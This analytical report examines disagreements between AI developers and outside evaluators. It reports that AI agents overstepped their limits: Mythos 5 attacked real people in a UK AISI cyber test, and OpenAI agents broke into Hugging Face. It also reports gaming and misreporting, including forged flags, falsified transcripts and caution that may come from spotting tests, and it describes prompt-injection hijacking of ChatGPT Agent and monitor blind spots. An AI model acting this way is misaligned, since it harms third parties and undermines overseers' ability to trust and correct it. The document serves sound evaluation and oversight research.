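Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic and AISI both replayed the incident from a point in the transcript, with quite different results. According to Kumari, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. In AISI's replays, six of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, frequently attacked even though they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

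The two teams probably measured different things. AISI's replays began with the malicious code ready to submit, so they tested whether a model would stop an attack already under way. Anthropic's figures are for starting an attack. A model that would rarely start one may still finish it after reading in its own notes that the work is nearly done. The choice of models may also have affected the results. The teams could check by running the same models from both starting points.

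Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved much better, but they disagree about the reason for the improvement. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked in their replays, mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised simulations too readily.

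Both explanations could be true, and each organisation hedged its own. The difference matters because improvements from better training should carry over to real work, while caution that depends on the model recognising a test may not. AISI had full chains of thought for every model it analysed, so it could study their reasoning. It couldn't test the training explanation because that would have required detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models, so outsiders currently have to rely on Anthropic's account.

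News coverage created another apparent conflict. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's view that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI's paper cites Anthropic's own analysis of an earlier incident in the company's tests, in which one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour. The two statements concern different incidents, so both can be true. The earlier incident is still relevant, because the invalid reasoning that could have misled the monitor also appeared in the later one.

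AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers for the test, but that is not a reason to dismiss the incident. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Mythos 5 ships without the classifiers that its generally available sibling, Fable 5, has, and that Anthropic offers it only to invited partners for defensive security work. The lack of classifiers therefore matched normal use, although the test differed from it in other ways.

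Anthropic's first public response, in August, focused more on the tests than on the model. It said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely (quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026), and promised its own investigation. AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It is also building real-time monitoring and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. AISI is sharing the incident transcripts with METR for an independent review, which seems wise because both existing analyses come from organisations involved in the incident.

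### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym. OpenAI published its account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a single outside report the same day. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR wrote that report, so it should not count as two independent confirmations, even though Redwood has its own web page for the investigation.

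METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes unusually good access. METR spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI set the period and questions to investigate and could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

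The outside report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compare as follows:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | May to July, including training runs | Mostly 7–13 July |
| First message board | 12 May, during training | 8 July, during the evaluation |
| Tasks behind the behaviour | 93% of those discussed on the board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved | Usually impossible tasks |
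| Why agents attacked Hugging Face | Looking up solutions online was "a primary driver" | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers |

The different dates for the message board do not reflect a disagreement. OpenAI wiped the original board when it rebuilt the affected system in early July, and the outside team was not asked to examine the earlier incidents in training.

The two accounts support each other on the tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the 898 in the evaluation but 93% of those discussed on the board. These tasks were not necessarily impossible, since a better model might solve some of them, but both teams concluded that agents with no honest way to succeed drove much of the activity.

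The assessments in these cases come closest to contradicting each other on the agents' motive. To complete a task, an agent had to find a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR therefore concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mostly to get information about the scorer. If so, they were not mainly looking for solutions, which they no longer needed.

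Yet OpenAI also gives most of this explanation in its own account. It says many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader. It also describes agents that searched other companies' systems for ExploitGym solutions on 9 July, and one that planned to copy a related dataset. Most likely, the agents looked for solutions at first and became mainly interested in the grader as the attack grew. If so, the accounts differ in emphasis. Counting the reasons agents gave each day could settle this.

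The remedy depends on why the agents attacked. If they did so mainly to get solutions, keeping solutions out of reach would remove much of the reason to attack. If they did so mainly to satisfy an imagined scorer, they might have attacked even with solutions out of reach, and removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to stop would be more useful. OpenAI discusses both problems.

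The evidence is imperfect. METR relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts. It also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale.

OpenAI used some of METR's findings in its own report and gave feedback on METR's draft, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI did not ask METR to verify it. When METR raised questions about the data after its first visit and noted gaps after its second, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model that was mainly responsible, delayed some training runs and tightened the isolation of its tests, but it describes these measures as responses to the incident, and it did not ask METR to assess its planned remedies. OpenAI has also said that, based on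 retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. METR's investigation can't confirm that claim because it examined only what the agents did and why.

### When a test finds no successful attacks

Conflicts over security tests often differ from other conflicts because one side reports that no attack succeeded. Suppose Heron's developer commissions a test of its coding agent against hidden malicious instructions, and the testers report that none of 1,000 attempts succeeded. An outside researcher then tries ten attacks, and seven succeed.

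Sample size can't explain the difference. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts means that the true success rate for those attacks is probably below 0.3%, while seven in ten means that the rate for the researcher's attacks is probably between 40% and 89%. If both tests used the same version and the same definition of success, the attacks must have been different, and each result may be accurate for its own set. The researcher's finding doesn't contradict the claim that those 1,000 attacks failed, but it does refute the general claim that the agent resists attacks. Ten attempts are enough for this because a single working attack is a counterexample. The testers' rate, though given to two decimal places, doesn't cover attacks they didn't try.

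If the researcher spent a week refining an attack before counting the ten attempts, the 70% figure measures how well that attack works, not how often Heron's agent fails in general.

In one American case, further analysis changed a reassuring conclusion. In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI understand the system's design before it attacked the released version. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but initially thought they were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It later combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate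 the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI overturned its own first conclusion, and OpenAI published the finding as an example of successful cooperation that had led to security improvements, so the two did not contradict each other here. If CAISI had stopped a few days earlier, it would probably have agreed with a developer's claim that the product was secure, but its agreement would have been very weak evidence for that claim.

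### Did an outside finding change a release?

There is no public evidence that a developer in any of these cases withheld or delayed a model because an outside assessor disagreed with it. AISI tested Astra before release, OpenAI released it on 3 September, and the 29.2% figure became public at the end of the month. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, initially to a group of testers, but it did so because of its own Critical rating. It kept that rating even though Irregular had seen no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

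The ChatGPT Agent findings led to improvements in a product that was already on sale. The incident in AISI's cyber tests led the institute to change how it runs them. Mythos 5 was already limited to selected partners when the incident happened.

Government intervention changed access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Kumari reports that the United States imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. By 30 June the government had lifted the controls, cleared Fable 5 for wider release and let a limited group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic was legally required to comply, so the case doesn't show that a developer will change its plans when an evaluator or institute disagrees with it.

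Developers may respond to outside findings more often than these cases suggest. An institute that tests a model before release usually gives its results to the developer in private, and a company that fixes a problem then has little reason to announce it. Published disagreements therefore overrepresent findings that developers didn't act on before release. A developer could correct this by stating in the system card what each outside assessor found before release and what the company did about it.

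## How can evaluation work be divided between routine and uncertain questions?

Outside assessors rarely have time to check everything a developer has tested. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave no external evaluator more than three weeks of continuous access, according to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind gave evaluators at most five weeks of access to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators with so little time should spend it on questions where a second team might well reach a different answer. The developer can answer the remaining questions itself, as long as someone audits its work.

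### What makes a question routine?

No official list of criteria seems to exist for AI models, but it is reasonable to call a question routine if it meets four conditions:

- The assessors agreed on the test before anyone saw the result, including the version of the model, the safeguards, the elicitation and the scoring rules.
- They know the test's margin of error, and the result is further than that from any threshold.
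- Someone has studied a comparable earlier model in depth and found that the test gave a correct picture of it.
- A wrong answer would do limited harm before anyone noticed and corrected it.

The last condition matters because even a good test is sometimes wrong. If Heron's developer overestimates how well the model summarises contracts, customers will complain and the developer can fix the problem. If the developer underestimates how much the model helps someone grow a dangerous virus, it may have no chance to correct the mistake.

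When a question meets all four conditions, the developer can answer it, or a program can run the test automatically on every new checkpoint. An auditor can then check a sample of the runs instead of repeating all the work. If the developer has graded 5% of its runs wrongly, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor has to pick those runs from complete records, since a developer could otherwise hand over only the runs that look good. This check catches bad grading but won't reveal a badly chosen test, so the auditor also needs to confirm that the four conditions still hold.

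### What does an uncertain question need?

A question that fails one of these conditions needs several independent teams, because one team's choice of software or computing budget can change a score as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The teams should choose their own methods, write down their conclusions before comparing them, and judge the risk themselves. In 2025, the outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, but Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. That arrangement suits routine questions, where everyone agrees on how to interpret the results, but not uncertain ones, where the interpretation is often disputed.

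Turning test results into an estimate of harm also requires expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how experts estimate what simplified tests imply about real attacks. There are fixed procedures for this, but few people know both AI and a field such as virology well enough to make such estimates. Some workshop participants wanted to try language models as substitute experts, but the estimates would then come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

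Since nobody can check such estimates against past catastrophes, the teams need to state their assumptions. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. Agreement between the results should raise confidence in them, while differences show which assumptions matter most. Two teams might put the yearly damage from attacks with Heron at $2 million and $50 million, but agree that vetting customers would prevent more of it than a better filter. The developer could then start vetting customers while the teams keep arguing about the total. But they would need a cautious upper estimate to decide whether Heron has crossed a threshold. Most current risk models can't provide one because they cover only a few of the ways harm could happen.

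In biology, for example, test scores alone may not settle an uncertain question. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, based on their own tests, that their models could meaningfully help novices. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with either a language model or only the internet. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without.

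The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless, though. The percentages are consistent with four successes among 77 people with a model and five among 76 without one, so one more success with a model would have erased nearly all of the difference. The 95% confidence interval (Newcombe's method) means that access to a model could have done anything from lowering the success rate by 10 percentage points to raising it by 7, which would have roughly doubled it. A trial would need about 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

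I still trust this trial more than a written test to show whether novices benefit, because it measured what people did in a laboratory. But it used models from mid-2025, and people with some training might gain more or less from a model than novices do. To assess a new model, experts would have to combine the trial's results with newer test scores and estimate how much has changed since the trial.

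### How much testing is proportionate?

Most questions don't need several teams and a laboratory trial. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes a way to decide how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. Its authors include staff of METR, Irregular and the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the proposal is not EU policy.

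EU law requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and Mougan and colleagues apply each requirement to evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. It should be realistic, tied to that risk and scientifically sound. It should also be able to detect meaningful changes in performance, which is difficult with a test that every model passes or every model fails.

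An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome evaluation would be at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what people learn from it. That depends on how risky the model seems, how confident people are in that estimate, how large the company is, and whether the company caused its own difficulties. For example, a developer that chooses its own launch date and leaves only one week for testing has weak grounds to object to a two-week test.

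Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, reach the top of the scale or suggest a higher risk. Testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, similarly says that companies will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

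The article illustrates this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but a success proves little. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but harder to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could require only HonestCyberEval at first and add the other two if a model did well on it.

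A failure on a cheap test is reassuring only if the test was cheap because the task was easy, a weakness of this approach that Mougan and colleagues don't dwell on. If the test was cheap because the model had no tools or a small token budget, those limits may have caused the failure, as they did on The Last Ones. Developers of the strongest models will save little because those models pass most cheap tests, so most of the savings will probably come from smaller models.

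Mougan and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a good way to measure how informative an evaluation is, and that the final choice requires a value judgement. Their method concerns which tests to run and doesn't settle who should run them.

### When does the EU require outside evaluators?

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise that, in addition to their own tests, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will evaluate their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company is exempt if its model has already proved comparably safe, or if it can't secure outside evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise it has to give them enough time, information, computing power and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

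The exception for comparably safe models is a legal version of the third condition for a routine question, which is that an earlier model has been well studied. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, explains the exception using Anthropic's three model sizes. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and puts similar safeguards on Sonnet and Haiku, it has very little left to do for them. That seems sensible, since a smaller model with the same training is unlikely to have dangerous abilities that the larger one lacks.

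The exception is riskier for a new generation of models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, a judgement that two models are similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. GPT-6 Astra looked safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's broad simulation but completed far more attacks in AISI's test. A company that relied only on the simulation could have argued that Astra was at least as safe as Sol and needed no outside evaluation. The comparison should therefore cover each risk separately, as well as any feature that the earlier model didn't have.

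The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is. Qualified evaluators are likely to be scarcest for the newest risks, where a second opinion would be most useful. A company that uses this exception should at least treat its own estimate as less certain.

Outside testing varied widely between models in 2025, when the EU's obligations took effect. The Future of Life Institute listed nine groups that tested GPT-5, including CAISI and AISI, but found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

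### How does aviation decide what to check?

Aviation regulators have divided work with manufacturers for much longer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) checks only some of the work an aircraft maker does to show that a design meets the rules. The maker splits this work into groups and proposes how closely EASA should check each one, and EASA decides. EASA's *Comment Response Document* lists four criteria for this decision: novelty, complexity, severity and the maker's performance. EASA deliberately kept the method simple and gave no criterion extra weight.

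EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* combines the criteria in two steps. Novelty, complexity and the maker's record determine the likelihood that a violation of the rules has gone unnoticed. EASA then combines that likelihood with how critical the violation would be to get a risk class from 1 to 4. This table merges the two steps. Each cell gives the class for critical work, then the class for non-critical work in brackets.

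| Maker's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 (1) | 2 (1) | 3 (2) |
| Medium | 2 (1) | 3 (2) | 4 (3) |
| Low or unknown | 3 (2) | 4 (3) | 4 (3) |

In Class 1, EASA verifies nothing. In Class 2 it typically reviews a small portion of the data, and in Class 3 it typically reviews a large amount and takes part in some of the tests. In Class 4 it interprets the test results in detail and takes part in many of the activities. EASA can look at any data regardless of the class, and it audits samples of the maker's files. It must always be involved in a few activities, such as setting an aircraft's operating limits.

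EASA counts a technology as novel if the maker has little experience with it, even if competitors have used it for years. By the same reasoning, a developer's first model that operates a web browser would count as novel, even though other companies already sell such models.

Doubtful cases go into the stricter category. In its guidance, EASA (2024) tells makers to classify work on an aircraft's handling as critical if they don't yet know whether it is. Makers also have to report anything that might affect EASA's level of involvement, and EASA then reconsiders that level.

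Work can also become routine over time. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/897* (2019) allowed approved makers to certify some major changes themselves if the changes were of limited novelty and the maker had performed well on similar changes that EASA had been involved in.

This only partly applies to AI. When a maker reuses an item, EASA can skip it because the part, its installation and its operation are basically the same as before. Retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so a good result for an earlier version is weaker evidence about the next one.

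### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could move the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail that helps keep the aircraft level. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system.

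A May 2012 briefing for the FAA mentioned MCAS in two lines across 482 slides, describing it as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds (Insurance Journal, 2020). At an internal meeting in June 2013, Boeing officials decided to keep portraying MCAS as a modification so that the FAA wouldn't require more work, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to a wide range of speeds.

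JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is a later review of the certification by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The team found that Boeing hadn't updated some certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. Bellamy (2019) notes that Boeing's engineers did not consider the system "new or novel". The team disagreed, because MCAS used the stabiliser to change how the pilot's controls felt, a use the regulations weren't written to cover. It believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood this, the agency would probably have demanded a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface with which pilots raise and lower the nose.

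Because MCAS looked routine, Boeing's doubtful assumption that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds also went unnoticed. In that time, the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The JATR team found no studies to support it, and some studies of other pilots had found much longer reaction times.

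The FAA's flight testers knew about the change in 2016, but key certification engineers told investigators that they didn't, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020). Boeing submitted its formal safety assessments of MCAS in November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a five-year process. FAA managers said such timing wasn't unusual.

The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. The JATR team did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use and which can be safe with proper oversight. It criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, and it noted signs of undue pressure on the employees who approved the work. An audit by the US transportation department's inspector general, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its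 Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded more harshly that a system in which a compliant aircraft can crash twice is fundamentally flawed.

The narrow 2012 version of MCAS might have deserved only a light check. The more serious failure came in 2016, when Boeing widened the system's role and nobody reconsidered how closely the FAA should examine it. An AI model can also gain tools, memory or permissions after assessors have sorted the questions about it as routine or uncertain, so they should sort them again after any such change.

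### Sorting the questions about a new model

Suppose Heron's developer wants to release a successor, Heron 2, which has had more training and keeps a notebook of customers' preferences between sessions. The developer, the evaluator and the institute draw up 40 questions. They classify 30 as routine, including whether the notebook leaks private data, and the developer answers these under audit. They send the other ten to outside teams. One of the ten is whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

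Testing then moves five of the routine questions up:

| Trigger | What happened | What the assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| A result near a threshold | Heron 2 takes over the water company's network in 66 of 100 runs. The developer has promised extra security at 70%. | The institute carries out 400 new runs. |
| Assessors on opposite sides | The developer finds that Heron 2 refuses 99% of requests for malware. The evaluator finds 70%. | Each team runs the other's requests. |
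| Signs of cheating | An audit of 60 coding runs finds nine in which the model read the hidden tests. | A second team repairs the test and publishes the score under each way of counting cheating. |
| A saturated test | Heron and Heron 2 both find 99% of the planted software flaws. | The evaluator builds a harder test. |
| A change in the design | The developer lets Heron 2 write instructions to itself in the notebook. | Two outside teams test whether it still respects its limits. |

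The question about the water company can soon move back to the routine group. With 66 successes in 100 runs, the true rate could be between 56% and 75%, so it is unclear whether it is above the 70% threshold. If the institute's 400 runs produce 256 successes, the range narrows to between 59% and 69%, just below the threshold. The institute should fix the number of runs in advance, because a team that stops as soon as it likes the result will often stop when chance has temporarily favored that result.

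Extra runs are not enough for the other questions. Before one of them moves back to routine evaluation, the assessors should find the cause of the problem and correct the test. The developer and an outside team should then use the corrected test separately and reach the same answer on several models. Even this agreement is limited evidence, because two teams whose answers differ on one model in five would still have a 51% chance of agreeing on three models in a row. It would take 14 agreements in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and few developers release that many comparable models. Audits should therefore continue after a question moves back.

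A few questions should never become routine. Even if everyone agreed on how to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a wrong answer could do enormous harm. Outside teams should keep checking such questions, just as the aviation regulator EASA keeps some activities for itself regardless of the manufacturer's record.

### Does whoever sorts the questions control the outcome?

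Questions classed as routine get less outside scrutiny, so a developer with something to hide would want to class them that way. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who led the House investigation of the 737 MAX, wrote to the inspector general about a Boeing document on how to describe MCAS to outsiders. They quote an instruction to keep a presentation to EASA consistent with the idea that MCAS was an addition to an older system. One of the people involved in the plan was a Boeing employee who acted on the FAA's behalf as an authorised representative.

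Under EASA's table, how a function is described can greatly change how much EASA checks. Suppose a maker with a high rating adds a critical flight-control function. If EASA accepts that the function is neither novel nor complex, it falls into Class 1 and EASA verifies nothing. If EASA considers it both novel and complex, it falls into Class 3 and EASA reviews a large amount of data.

Letting someone other than the developer decide which questions are routine helps, but isn't enough. The FAA could have examined MCAS more closely but didn't, largely because it relied on Boeing's account of what the system did. Whoever sorts the questions about an AI model needs direct access to the engineers and a full list of changes since the last version.

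Outside assessors have interests too. An evaluator that sells its services gains work when more questions count as uncertain, and an institute gains influence. The proportionality article discloses a coauthor's equity interest in Irregular. This doesn't show bias, but assessors who are independent of developers can still have commercial interests. If evaluators did all the sorting, they would probably class too many questions as uncertain.

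A better arrangement would leave less to discretion. Before testing starts, the assessors could agree on what makes a question uncertain, for example a result whose margin of error includes a threshold. Any assessor could change a question from routine to uncertain by giving a written reason, but changing one from uncertain to routine would require the consent of at least one outside assessor. Questions whose category is in doubt would start as uncertain. Outside teams could also examine a few routine questions at random. If five of Heron 2's 30 routine questions were in the wrong category, three random picks would include at least one of the five 43% of the time, and six picks would do so 70% of the time.

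This work requires people, who are in short supply. The JATR team thought that a lack of staff may have left too few FAA specialists working on the 737 MAX, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop considered AI evaluation under-resourced too. If there are more uncertain questions than outside teams can handle, someone has to decide which to examine first, and that person regains some of the control that the rules were meant to remove. The assessors should publish the full list of questions, with each question's category and the reason for putting it there, so that others can see what developers and evaluators chose not to examine.

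## How can assessors find the cause of a disagreement and narrow it?

When two teams disagree about a model, each can usually reproduce its own result. Heron 2's developer found that the model refuses 99% of requests for malware, and the evaluator found 70%. More runs by either team would make its figure more precise but wouldn't explain the gap.

No standard procedure for explaining such gaps seems to exist in AI. The order below is a suggestion that puts the cheapest checks first.

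| Step | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that both sides tested the same model with the same safeguards | Conflicts caused by a different checkpoint or filter | Differences in method |
| 2. Exchange methods and transcripts | Differences in tools, budget, scoring and cheating | Which settings best match real use |
| 3. Rerun each other's tests | Whether the gap comes from the test or from the team running it | Whether either test predicts harm |
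| 4. List the assumptions | Where the reasoning from result to risk diverges | Whether a disputed assumption is true |
| 5. Name the finding that would change each side's mind | Which study to do next | Differences in values, and questions no feasible study can answer |

Assessors can first check whether they tested the same model. The developer can compute a hash of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, and give it to every assessor. An evaluator who reaches the model over the internet can't verify the hash, but both teams can send the model the same few hundred requests and compare the answers.

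In the second step, the teams need complete records of the runs, because people describing their own methods leave out what they take for granted, such as the internet access in CAISI's coding tests. But an institute may be unable to show a developer its attack scenarios, and the developer may not want to reveal how its filters work. In that case, someone both sides trust could read both records and report only the differences that affect the score.

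The third step needs all four combinations of team and test. Suppose the two teams get these refusal rates for Heron 2:

| | Developer's requests | Evaluator's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's team | 99% | 71% |
| Evaluator's team | 98% | 70% |

The choice of requests explains about 28 points of the 29-point gap. If the developer's team had also scored 99% on the evaluator's requests, the choice of requests would explain almost none of the gap, and the teams would look for a hidden setting or a difference in grading.

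The swap doesn't show which requests make the better test. The developer's requests might ask for malware outright, while the evaluator's disguise it as security work. The 99% figure would then apply to careless users and the 70% figure to more determined ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a partial swap in the summer of 2025, each running its own alignment tests on the other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed. Each published its results as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were at least as well aligned as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In OpenAI's tests of factual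 accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

The models are now old, but the method is still useful because it subjects each company's models to tests the company did not design. However, the companies swapped models but not tests, so if they had disagreed about o3, they would still have needed to run each other's tests to find out why. Swapping tests as well would not have settled how to judge the refusal results, since two people can accept the figures and still disagree about whether declining to answer is better than guessing.

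### Declared assumptions

Once assessors agree on the measurements, they can compare the assumptions that lead from a measurement to a conclusion about risk. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators should require developers to list and justify these assumptions, and that outside experts should review the justifications. For an existing model they name three:

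- The threat models cover all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test could not carry out the dangerous task either.
- The testers' elicitation was adequate.

They add seven for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the danger for testers to catch them.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems might find a route to harm that no human considered or deliberately underperform in tests. They propose halting development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. Many people will reject that rule because it would probably stop much of today's frontier development, but the list of assumptions is useful even without it.

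To find the cause of a disagreement, each side should fill in the list separately and state its confidence in each item. If the developer writes that nobody can steal the weights and the institute writes that a foreign intelligence service probably can, they have found a cause without running another test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already does part of this. Its misalignment section rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is close to the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list. In a section on limitations, Anthropic adds that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

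A list of assumptions includes only the ones its writer noticed. Someone who doubts the conclusion is more likely to spot the others, which is a good reason to have an outsider review the whole argument.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published written reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, starting with a pilot report on sabotage by AI models (METR, 2025). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) shows in detail how such a review works. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

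METR picked out the main claims and rated each on its reasoning, the information provided and whether METR agreed with it. It also graded every objection as "minor" (very unlikely to change the main conclusion), "significant" (introducing meaningful uncertainty) or "critical" (likely to change the conclusion). None of the objections were critical.

METR's most serious objections concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which the company relied on because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% and someone who thought it was 0.1% would have given the same answer. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic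 contacted them to clarify. METR warned that such selective follow-up could push answers towards lower risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

METR also found two gaps in the argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous research without arguing that AI research would be automated first. Anthropic also considered only full automation, though progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

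METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, 19 days after the review officially began, and a draft review on 14 April. The exchange corrected one clear error. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing response as a no. Anthropic was expected to correct the report, so METR updated its review to remove one significant and one minor issue. METR's objections to the survey's design and to the argument remained.

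METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. The two organisations therefore reached the same conclusion for partly different reasons, and anyone who read only their conclusions would have overestimated how much they agreed.

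The latest review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

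METR had much better access this time, but it could publish less of what it saw:

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated R&D | The report, a non-public supplement and correspondence | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Only the internal version of the report | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
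| 5 November 2026, automated R&D, with a companion assessment | The private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

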